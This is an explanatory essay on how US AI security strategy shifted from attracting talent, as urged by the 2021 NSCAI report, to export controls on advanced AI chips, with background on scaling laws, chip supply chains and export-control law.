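# The shift from talent to computing power in US AI security strategy

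## People, research money and chips as tools of AI policy

Since the late 2010s the United States government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, above all in its rivalry with China. It can affect who leads in the technology by admitting and training skilled people, paying for research, subsidising factories, or keeping a rival from buying what it needs. Around 2019 to 2021, advisers in Washington gave priority to skilled people. By the mid-2020s the government relied mainly on export controls, legal limits on sending goods and know-how abroad, and focused them on the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

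Two documents published nineteen months apart show the shift from talent to computing power. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, published its final report. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, the summary of the report's chapter on government staff, opens by predicting that the AI competition will go to "the side with the best, most diverse and tech-savvy talent", not the side with the best technology. On 7 October 2022 the government made its largest move on AI up to that time by introducing new export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), almost eight weeks before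 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public notice.

Some of the same people worked on both documents. McGuire (2025), a former official, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the most powerful instruments the country has against China. He had worked on export controls at the commission, the White House and the State Department. Officials therefore already saw chips as a policy tool before 2022, when they became a higher priority.

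### Inputs and instruments

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher who joined the White House in 2021, summarized modern AI in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." A machine learning program picks up patterns from examples, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote. The examples are the data, and the algorithms are the procedures by which the program learns from them. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic, measured in operations or in chips.

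Buchanan's example was GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes. They designed a model with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and trained it on powerful computers for days to predict the next word. The arithmetic used to train a model is called training compute. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, which also requires compute each time.

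Buchanan's triad does not include people, though they write the algorithms, choose the data and build the machines. How much they matter relative to compute is disputed. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from a Washington think tank, cites a press report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. That shows what a leading company has to pay for, but it does not prove that chips are harder to replace than the few people who know how to use them.

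Each policy instrument affects only some of these inputs. "Talent policy" here means the first two rows of the table.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Direction | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas and residence permits | People from abroad | Promotes AI at home | Congress sets the categories and most caps; the executive runs the system |
| Fellowships, training, public-sector hiring | People, including government staff | Promotes AI at home | Congress for money and new institutions; agencies for hiring practice |
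| Research grants | People and algorithms, and the compute and data that researchers use | Promotes AI at home | Congress provides the money; agencies choose the projects |
| Factory subsidies | Compute, through the supply of chips | Promotes AI at home | Congress |
| Export licences | Compute, and some transfers of knowledge between people | Denies inputs to a rival | The executive, under a 2018 law |

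The third column matters because the government can promote and deny the same input at once. The CHIPS Act of 2022 appropriated more than $50 billion over six years for chip research and manufacturing in the United States, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. BIS described that law as a way to promote American and allied leadership, and its own export controls as a way to restrict China's access to key technologies. The government can attract people far more easily than it can deny them to China. A visa can bring a Chinese engineer to California, but no American agency can stop Chinese universities from training engineers. The closest the government can come to denial is to stop Americans from helping. The October 2022 rule required US persons to get a licence to support certain Chinese chip factories.

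The last column helps explain the speed of events. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president standing authority to control "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Before that, presidents had run the system on emergency powers for years. BIS can therefore act without a vote in Congress. Its limits on chipmaking equipment took effect the day it filed the October 2022 rule, and its limits on advanced chips took effect two weeks later. Both applied before the public comment period ended, 60 days after publication. A new fellowship programme or factory subsidy, by contrast, has to wait for Congress to appropriate money.

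Both routes have recently been tried on remote access, which lets Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to close that gap, but as of mid-November 2026 it had passed only the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS issued its own rule, which was published and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

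Officials can withdraw chip export rules without Congress, just as they can issue them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Partly for that reason, some members of Congress want statutes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding a slate of chip bills, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

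### What an AI chip is and who makes it

A chip is a piece of silicon, usually smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. An ordinary computer's central processor handles a modest number of varied tasks very quickly, while an AI chip does an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training and running a model involves. The best-known kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first built to draw images. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, connected so they can constantly exchange results.

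These chips also need a steady supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory, layers of memory stacked vertically and placed beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives speeds of about 25 gigabytes a second for traditional memory and 3.35 terabytes a second for high-bandwidth memory, which is more than 130 times as fast. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all high-bandwidth memory in 2023.

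Only a few firms can also do each of the other steps. Nvidia, a Californian company that designs chips but does not manufacture them, has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, according to figures IAPS gathered in the mid-2020s. AMD, also American, is a smaller competitor. The designers use specialised software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and send their designs to a factory, or "fab". For the most advanced processors, the manufacturer is almost always TSMC in Taiwan, which has about 90 percent of leading-edge production.

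TSMC in turn depends on its toolmakers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. ASML itself relies on Cymer, an American maker of light sources.

A step in a supply chain that only a few firms or countries control is a chokepoint, because they can deny it to everyone else. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, write the design software and build many of the tools used to make them, although the United States does not make the chips in quantity. It has no comparable leverage over the supply of people or published algorithms. Its leverage over chips depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperating, or on a legal means of reaching their companies whether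 or not they do.

### How export control law works

An American company that wants to sell an item abroad has to know what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of dual-use goods, software and technology. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination and the reason it is controlled. Most listed technology sold to China used to go without one. In 2020 American firms exported $22.6 billion of it to China, nearly 98 percent without a licence, according to an earlier brief, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

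When a sale needs a licence, officials review the exporter's application under a stated policy. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts. Under a "presumption of denial", they start by assuming they will refuse. Some lawyers regard this as a ban in practice, though BIS has made clear that it leaves room for approvals. A change of review policy can matter as much as a change to the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, then the company's second-best AI chip, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China while keeping it under control.

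Some export controls apply to specific customers. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whom the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them many items that other customers can buy without one. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves each addition. The method's weakness is that it restricts only those named on the list. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was already listed when it sold its phone business Honor to a state-backed consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS did not list Honor, which resumed business with American suppliers.

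The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods that a foreign company makes outside the United States using certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips for Huawei. A fab in Taiwan that used American tools then needed an American licence to fill Huawei's orders, even if no part of the finished chip had ever been in the United States. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor* (2025) reviewed allies' laws and found that these countries often lack equivalents of this rule and of the Entity List, but can generally impose some chip controls if they choose to. A lack of legal authority is therefore only part of the reason when an ally does not follow Washington.

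Export law also applies to people inside the United States. If a company or university releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country of nationality. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an employer needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national if sending it to that person's home country would require one. Permanent residents are exempt. A chip-equipment firm can therefore show a design to a Chinese engineer with a green card but may need a licence to show it to one on a temporary visa. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical users of these licences. Each time BIS adds a chip technology to the controls on China, it also makes some Chinese nationals harder to employ, which works against any policy of recruiting them.

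### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act inside the annual defence act, which also creates the AI commission |
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
| March 2021 | The AI commission publishes its final report |
| August 2022 | The CHIPS and Science Act becomes law |
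| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases its controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits to catch models that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more companies on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
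| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales to China of the H20, a reduced Nvidia chip |
| January 2026 | BIS opens a path for H200 sales to China |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect |

### Three meanings of "displaced"

Whether chips displaced people in American strategy depends on whether one looks at what commissions, strategy documents and speeches put first, what Congress funds, or what officials do with the powers they have. These can change independently. For example, a report can recommend a new academy that Congress never funds. The October 2022 export controls came with no appropriation, so a ranking of policies by spending would place them far below the CHIPS Act and perhaps below a mid-sized scholarship programme.

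An announced restriction may not stop exports, because officials can still license them. Between November 2020 and April 2021, while Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC were under Entity List restrictions, BIS reportedly approved licences for more than $100 billion in exports to the two companies.

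## The 2021 AI commission report and its emphasis on talent

The NSCAI's final report is the fullest official case for prioritising talent. The commission sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair.

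Buchanan's triad left people out, but the overview page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* puts talent first among six things that AI requires. *AI commission immigrants key to America's tech competitiveness*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reproduced the strategy's four pillars. The first was winning the talent competition, followed by promoting innovation, protecting American advantages and building a favourable international order. Export controls were part of the third pillar.

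### Shortages in government and in the country

The commissioners saw shortages of skilled people in the government and in the country as a whole, but their boldest claims concern the government. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the "human deficit" the greatest single obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. Chapter 6, which is about staff in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, opens with the forecast that the best talent would beat the best technology. The chapter's evidence helps explain why agencies were slow to adopt AI, but it gives little reason to think that people matter more than technology in a contest between countries.

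NSCAI noted that government agencies pay less than companies, hire slowly and take a long time to grant security clearances, but it did not think pay was the main obstacle to recruiting technologists. Technologists believed, too often correctly, that they would not do meaningful work with modern tools in government. An agency without technologists relies on contractors, and eventually it no longer understands the technology well enough to judge what they are selling.

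To show the scale of the shortage, the commission compared more than 430,000 open computer science jobs with 71,000 new graduates a year. The figures came from Code.org, a non-profit that campaigns for computer science teaching. They exaggerate the gap because people who change jobs or retrain also fill vacancies, and the figures cover all of computing, not AI in particular.

The commission wanted new institutions to fill the gap. Departments would set up Digital Corps, modelled on the Army Medical Corps, with their own career rules for technical staff. A civilian reserve would bring in outside experts for at least 38 days a year. The most ambitious proposal was a US Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university for future civil servants. Its students would pay nothing and owe five years of federal service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. As first proposed, it would have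 cost $40 million to set up over two years and enrolled 500 students after three, Federal News Network reported. On that timetable, with a four-year degree, the first graduates would have started work around 2028, about three years after the commission's 2025 target for the government to be ready for AI.

### The case for talent as the main tool

NSCAI's *The Talent Competition*, the summary of chapter 10, makes the wider argument about the country. It begins with the scarcity of AI specialists, although nobody knew how many there were. Element AI, a Canadian company, estimated in 2018 that about 22,000 people with doctorates could do AI research. The Chinese company Tencent put the number of researchers and practitioners at 300,000, and the data firm Diffbot counted over 700,000 people with machine learning skills. The differences matter because one country could hope to gather a large share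 of 22,000 people but not of 700,000. Commissioner Gilman Louie seemed to have the smaller group in mind when he told House subcommittees that China knew it could not compete with America's top 1 percent in AI, according to The Washington Times (2021).

The United States could get more AI specialists only from its own schools or from abroad. The number of American-born students in AI doctoral programmes had not risen since 1990, and the commission judged that education could not meet demand for the foreseeable future. Immigration was faster, and the United States was unusually good at attracting skilled immigrants. In 2013 it had fifteen times as many immigrant inventors as there were American inventors living abroad, while Canada, Germany and Britain all lost more inventors than they gained.

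NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021), which turned chapter 10 into instructions for Congress and agencies, explicitly proposed to draw talent to the United States "and, just as important, away from competing countries". China's leaders would then have to choose between losing more of their best people and forbidding them to study and work in America. In a footnote to its January 2021 draft, NSCAI cited a count by MacroPolo, a think tank that studies China. Of 2,800 Chinese participants in NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2009 and 2018, about three-quarters were working outside China.

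MacroPolo's count is better evidence than the inventor figures, which cover every field and were eight years old when the commission reported. But it does not measure China's loss, because some of those researchers might never have reached the conference if they had stayed in China, and others could return later with what they had learned.

The commission concluded that America's immigration advantage would be harder for other countries to copy than its money or hardware. The October 2022 controls, by contrast, were based on the judgement that China could not soon replace the most advanced chips and tools if it lost access to them.

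Some politicians thought that welcoming Chinese researchers would help China acquire American technology. Senator Tom Cotton wanted to keep Chinese nationals out of American science and technology courses, though they could still study the humanities. The commissioners agreed that unwanted technology transfers happened but called immigration limits "far too blunt a tool". They argued that American companies would follow the talent abroad and move research to places where it was easier to steal. According to CSET, Schmidt told a congressional hearing that Chinese researchers were the leading authors of the key AI papers, and that getting rid of them would hurt American leadership.

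The commission preferred narrower checks. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed plan for its chapter on protecting technology, recommended special visa reviews for advanced students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to foreign militaries or intelligence services. It also recommended closer scrutiny of federal research grant recipients' foreign ties.

### How common the view was

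Washington think tanks had made much of this case two years earlier. CSET announced a September 2019 study under the title *Restrictive immigration policies threaten U.S. AI sector*. That December, Martijn Rasser and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *The American AI Century*, which called on Congress to admit more workers on H-1B visas, the main temporary permit for skilled foreigners, and to raise federal AI research funding to $25 billion a year by 2025. In *Attracting and educating science and technology workforce*, the Council on Foreign Relations called for up to 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in science and engineering.

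These groups drew on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The commission took its scholarship numbers from the Council. It cited CSET on the scarcity of talent, the loss of foreign students and the claim that immigration limits were too blunt. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was a commissioner.

The view was still current in October 2021, when CSIS published *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* by Remco Zwetsloot, who had written several of the CSET studies. He called the ability to attract foreign talent perhaps the only lasting advantage the United States had over China. On the left, The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* attacked the commission for promoting an arms race, a complaint that applies to chip controls at least as much as to scholarships.

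### What became of the proposals

The commission gave figures for most of its recommendations. The research figures come from NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Blueprint for Action* (2021). In the table, STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Proposal | Scale | Position at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start; first class of 500 | No law |
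| Civilian digital reserve | At least 38 days' work a year per member | No law |
| Second National Defense Education Act | 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts; $7.2 billion over five years | No such act |
| Green cards for foreign STEM PhDs from US universities | No numerical cap | Congress dropped a similar provision in 2022 |
| More employment-based green cards | From 140,000 to 280,000 a year | No law |
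| New visas for entrepreneurs and for emerging technologies | No fixed number | No law |
| Easier use of the O-1 visa and the International Entrepreneur Rule | No new law needed | Agencies acted in 2021 and 2022 |
| Non-defence AI research funding | From about $1 billion to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Congress did not adopt the schedule |
| National Technology Foundation | $20 billion a year by 2026 | A technology directorate in the existing National Science Foundation instead |
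| More National AI Research Institutes | 30 more for $600 million | 11 more in 2021 |

The proposed education act was modelled on the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The earlier act authorised more than $1 billion for loans, fellowships and teaching. The commission credited it with helping to win the space race and noted that college enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. However, baby boomers reached college age in that decade, so the act accounts for only part of the increase. In February 2025 a task force of more than 70 scientists, executives and former officials was still asking for a modern version, according to Axios' *Science and tech leaders unveil US action plan* (2025). The proposed academy made no more progress. After the commission had reported, GAO discussed it with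 federal technology leaders as one of several possible ways to find digital staff.

Immigration was the hardest part politically, as the commissioners knew. They wanted a visa for entrepreneurs, but admitted in a footnote that attempts to legislate one had so far "proven politically infeasible". They also cited a 2013 bill that would have exempted foreign graduates with American master's degrees or doctorates in STEM from green-card caps. The Senate passed it as part of a general immigration reform, but it did not pass the House. President Biden's US Citizenship Act, introduced in 2021, combined several of the commission's ideas with a path to citizenship for people living in the country illegally, and it also failed.

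Even members of Congress who wanted more foreign engineers therefore had to settle far more divisive questions first. Mark Barteau, who chaired a National Academies committee on scientific talent, called Congress's failure to separate the two issues "a self-inflicted wound" (Amsterdam News, 2024). The best chance came with the competition bill that Congress was negotiating in April 2022. That month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Immigration Could Decide the U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Race* (2022) urged members to keep an immigration provision in the bill. The final law left out green cards for STEM graduates.

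Agencies could make some changes without Congress. In May 2021 the Department of Homeland Security dropped a plan to abolish the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets founders of promising companies stay in the country temporarily. In January 2022 the immigration service published clearer guidance for scientists and engineers on the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. The O-1 has no annual cap, but the government was issuing only about 15,000 to 18,000 new O-1 visas a year when the commission reported. Applicants had to meet three of eight criteria, which suited professors with publications better than engineers in industry.

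### Research money and access to compute

The $32 billion for AI research, an increase of five doublings, would have brought federal funding for the field close to that for biomedicine. The commission's draft gives some evidence of unmet need. In 2018 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of computer science, funded $165 million of core AI research and rejected another $185 million in well-rated proposals for lack of money. Funding those proposals too would have taken a little more than one doubling. The rest of the increase depended on the commission's belief that the field would keep growing and that the government should help direct it.

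Some of this money would have bought computing power. Professors were leaving for companies partly because companies had better machines and more data. The commission therefore proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared service that would give academics and students subsidised computing. Congress had already acted on the commission's earlier advice by creating a task force to plan the resource, as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The same act set up a White House office to coordinate AI research and authorised more funding, so the commission had some successes before it published its final report.

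Schmidt and Work worried that soon only a few big companies and powerful states could afford to make the biggest breakthroughs. The commissioners thus understood that compute was becoming a barrier to frontier research. They discussed compute mainly as something American academics lacked, and much less as something the US government could deny to China.

### Chips in the commission's plan

Hardware nevertheless had its own chapter. In its executive summary, NSCAI's *Final Report* called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in cutting-edge chips. A generation is a step to smaller and denser circuits, which the industry labels in nanometres. Chipmakers have usually needed two or three years for each step, so the goal implied a lead of roughly four to six years. Regulators had long tried to keep China's chip industry that far behind, according to The Financial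 Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, so the goal would have turned an existing practice into policy.

To rebuild domestic chip manufacturing, the commission asked for about $35 billion and a 40 percent tax credit for chipmaking tools. The week before, President Biden had promised to support $37 billion in similar measures. The chip money was almost five times the $7.2 billion for scholarships and fellowships, and nearly as much as the $40 billion the chairs wanted for AI research. Talent was therefore not the largest expense in the commission's plan. Its immigration proposals would have cost the government little, but they lacked the votes to pass Congress.

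The commission also wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of two kinds of machine that print circuits on silicon: ASML's extreme ultraviolet equipment, and an older type that uses argon fluoride lasers and can make chips at 16 nanometres and below. Denying both would make it hard for China to build the most advanced factories and to repair the equipment in those it already had. If that did not work, officials could look for further chokepoints.

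The commissioners thought that export controls on algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already widely available. They warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could seriously damage the American chip industry and make the country less competitive. They also did not want controls to replace investment. "Our No. 1 'protect' strategy is to run faster", a commission official told reporters. The government was also poorly prepared to impose more controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed control, but by March 2021 the department had not named any.

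The 2022 shift made export controls a higher priority and extended them from chipmaking machines to AI chips themselves. Under the commission's plan, American companies could have kept selling their best AI chips to China, provided they certified that buyers would not use the chips for mass surveillance or other human rights abuses and sent BIS a quarterly list of their sales.

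## The argument for computing power, 2018 to 2022

Researchers at OpenAI measured how AI models improve with more compute. Analysts at CSET, whose studies of immigration had supported the commission's case for talent, used those measurements to argue for keeping AI chips themselves from China.

### Measuring the growth of compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in May 2018, estimated how much arithmetic, or compute, had gone into training the best-known AI systems since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, had used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made modern methods popular in 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It would have grown only sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power about every two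 years.

Amodei and Hernandez measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day, or about 10²⁰ operations, which would take a laptop roughly a year. They estimated a system's total either by counting the operations from the design of the program or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez hoped to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the quantity has grown 300,000-fold.

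"AI and Compute" focused on compute partly because it was "unusually quantifiable", while data and new algorithms were hard to track. Being easier to measure does not make compute the most important input. The paper also tracked systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes those systems rather than AI research in general. It recommended that governments consider more funding for academic research, and did not propose export controls.

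### The scaling law

Amodei and Hernandez had shown that developers were using more compute, but not how much it improved their models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured this for language models, which predict text, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested how well each model predicted the next token in text it had not seen.

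The score is called the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over many tokens. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss followed a simple curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that they fitted to their results. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training. With ten times the compute, the constant cancels out:

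L(10C) / L(C) = 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89

So ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The same sum gives the other rows of this table.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

These returns are poor. At around 400 petaflop/s-days of compute, the formula implies that a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, and ten times the compute raises that to about 17 percent. (The exact figures depend on how the text is split into tokens.) But the returns were steady across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer could estimate the benefit of a much larger run before paying for it.

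The design of the model seemed to matter much less. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with little effect, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. This made hardware look more important than ingenuity, but they were mostly varying a single design, the transformer, which was itself a recent invention. Google researchers had introduced it in 2017, and it predicted the later tokens of a passage better than an older design did, though the two did equally well on early tokens.

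Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the law and could not say when to trust it. They knew it had to fail eventually, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. They roughly estimated that it would break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. A later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall and applies the power law only to the loss above it. The book treats the law as a local description of experiments, not as a theorem.

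### GPT-3 and the cost of training

A lower loss is useful only if it brings skills that people want. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with much the same method as OpenAI's previous model. They put instructions and sometimes a few examples into the prompt instead of retraining the models for each task. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the largest model got 64.3 percent of answers right without examples and 71.2 percent with them. The second score matched or beat those of specially trained models working under the same conditions.

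Average scores on 42 tests rose with model size, although Brown and colleagues warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Even the largest model struggled with some reading-comprehension tests and with judging whether one statement follows from another.

GPT-3 also shows how outsiders can estimate training compute. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

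training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Four months after Kaplan and colleagues published their estimate, OpenAI had already reached a third of the amount of computation by which they expected the law to break down.

By 2020 there was good evidence that more compute made models better, but most of it came from one company. Amodei helped write all three studies.

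### From measurements to strategy

CSET was interested in AI exports from the start. In January 2019 it told the Commerce Department, which was reviewing controls on emerging technologies, that democratic countries ran substantial risks if they lost their lead in AI (CSET, 2019). In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Buchanan, then at the centre, explained why compute mattered to that lead. He wrote that policymakers talked constantly about data and algorithms, two parts of his triad, and that China did well in both. They treated the third, compute, as a "boring commodity", although it gave the United States and its allies leverage over China.

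Saif Khan, also at CSET, worked out the details in a series of papers on chips. Together, the OpenAI and CSET texts support an argument with four premises:

1. The most capable AI systems are the ones trained with the most compute.
2. Governments can count chips and withhold them, but cannot do the same with people, ideas and data.
3. The United States and its allies control steps in chipmaking that China cannot soon replace.
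4. If they deny China the chips, or the tools to make them, they will keep a lead in AI.

Buchanan later said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he could not prove his hypotheses about compute when he joined the White House in 2021. By late 2025, he thought events had borne them out.

### Compute and capability

The OpenAI studies supported the first premise mainly for large, general-purpose text models. Other important systems needed far less compute. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI processors, probably for tens of thousands of dollars. A country without many advanced chips could still build a system like that.

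Better algorithms also reduce the compute a task requires. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and by 2019 was one forty-fourth of what it had been in 2012. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reported that the transformer surpassed a machine translation method from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. If the 16-month trend held across all AI tasks, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would reach the rival's current level about four and a half years later, so denying China chips would delay its progress but not stop it.

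The leader can use better algorithms too, so the follower reaches only the leader's former position. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) also pointed out that compute had grown much faster than efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that hardware contributed more than efficiency did to the record-setting systems of those years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this premise, calling it a hardware-centred view that AI has outgrown.

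### What officials can count and withhold

CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in April 2020, argued that attention "naturally" fell on chips because general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) later explained why. People can copy and share data, algorithms and finished models, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Chips are physical objects, and few factories can make good ones. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) reported that the factories able to make up-to-date AI chips account for 8.5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity.

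People are harder to copy than software, but counting them is more difficult than counting chips, as the widely differing estimates in the commission's report showed.

However, chips were harder to count than the argument implied. Amodei and Hernandez had counted the operations used to train published systems, but an official could not use that count to find out who owned which chips. Lohn and Musser had to guess from Nvidia's revenue how many AI processors went into data centres each year. Their estimate was about 35 million, which they said was probably much too high. Most graphics processors went into personal computers, gaming and cryptocurrency mining. Researchers also commonly rented AI chips from cloud services, and a limit on chip shipments does not restrict these rentals.

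### Who holds the chokepoint

In December 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography, the printing of circuits with light, as the main chokepoint. Nikon of Japan was the only other firm selling machines even one step below ASML's best. Without these machines and other tools from allied countries, Khan expected China's factories eventually to fall back to 90-nanometre chips at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or smaller. Fifteen months later, the commission recommended denying China the same machines.

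China's record gave some support to the view that it could not quickly build its own chip industry. Buchanan recounted that Chinese planners set out in 1977 to create a competitive one within several years. They failed, and the government tried again in 2014 with a large investment fund meant to help China meet 80 percent of its own demand for chips by 2030. By 2020 it still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China.

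Khan thought it very likely that China would fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade. In an endnote, he explained that China's main problem was a lack of technical know-how, the skills engineers learn on the job, more than a lack of money, blueprints or machines to take apart. He did not know how long China would need to acquire that know-how, whether by importing it or through practice.

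The contrast between chips and talent is weaker than it appears, because the chokepoint on chipmaking machines also depended on talent. The machines were hard to copy because few people knew how to build them, and China had a shortage of people with those skills. If Chinese firms trained or recruited enough engineers, the chokepoint would weaken. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* likewise described the chokepoint inputs as available only from the United States and its allies "for now".

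The United States also needed Dutch and Japanese help to restrict exports of photolithography equipment. Buchanan noted that in 2018 the Trump administration had persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of a $150 million machine to China. Khan suggested that if the Dutch refused to do more, the United States and Japan could withhold other types of chipmaking tools in which their own companies dominated.

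### Dependence or denial

China could still train AI models without access to the best chips, but training would cost more. Khan estimated that up-to-date chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as similar older ones over a three-year life. For training, specialised AI chips had a further 10- to 1,000-fold advantage over ordinary processors.

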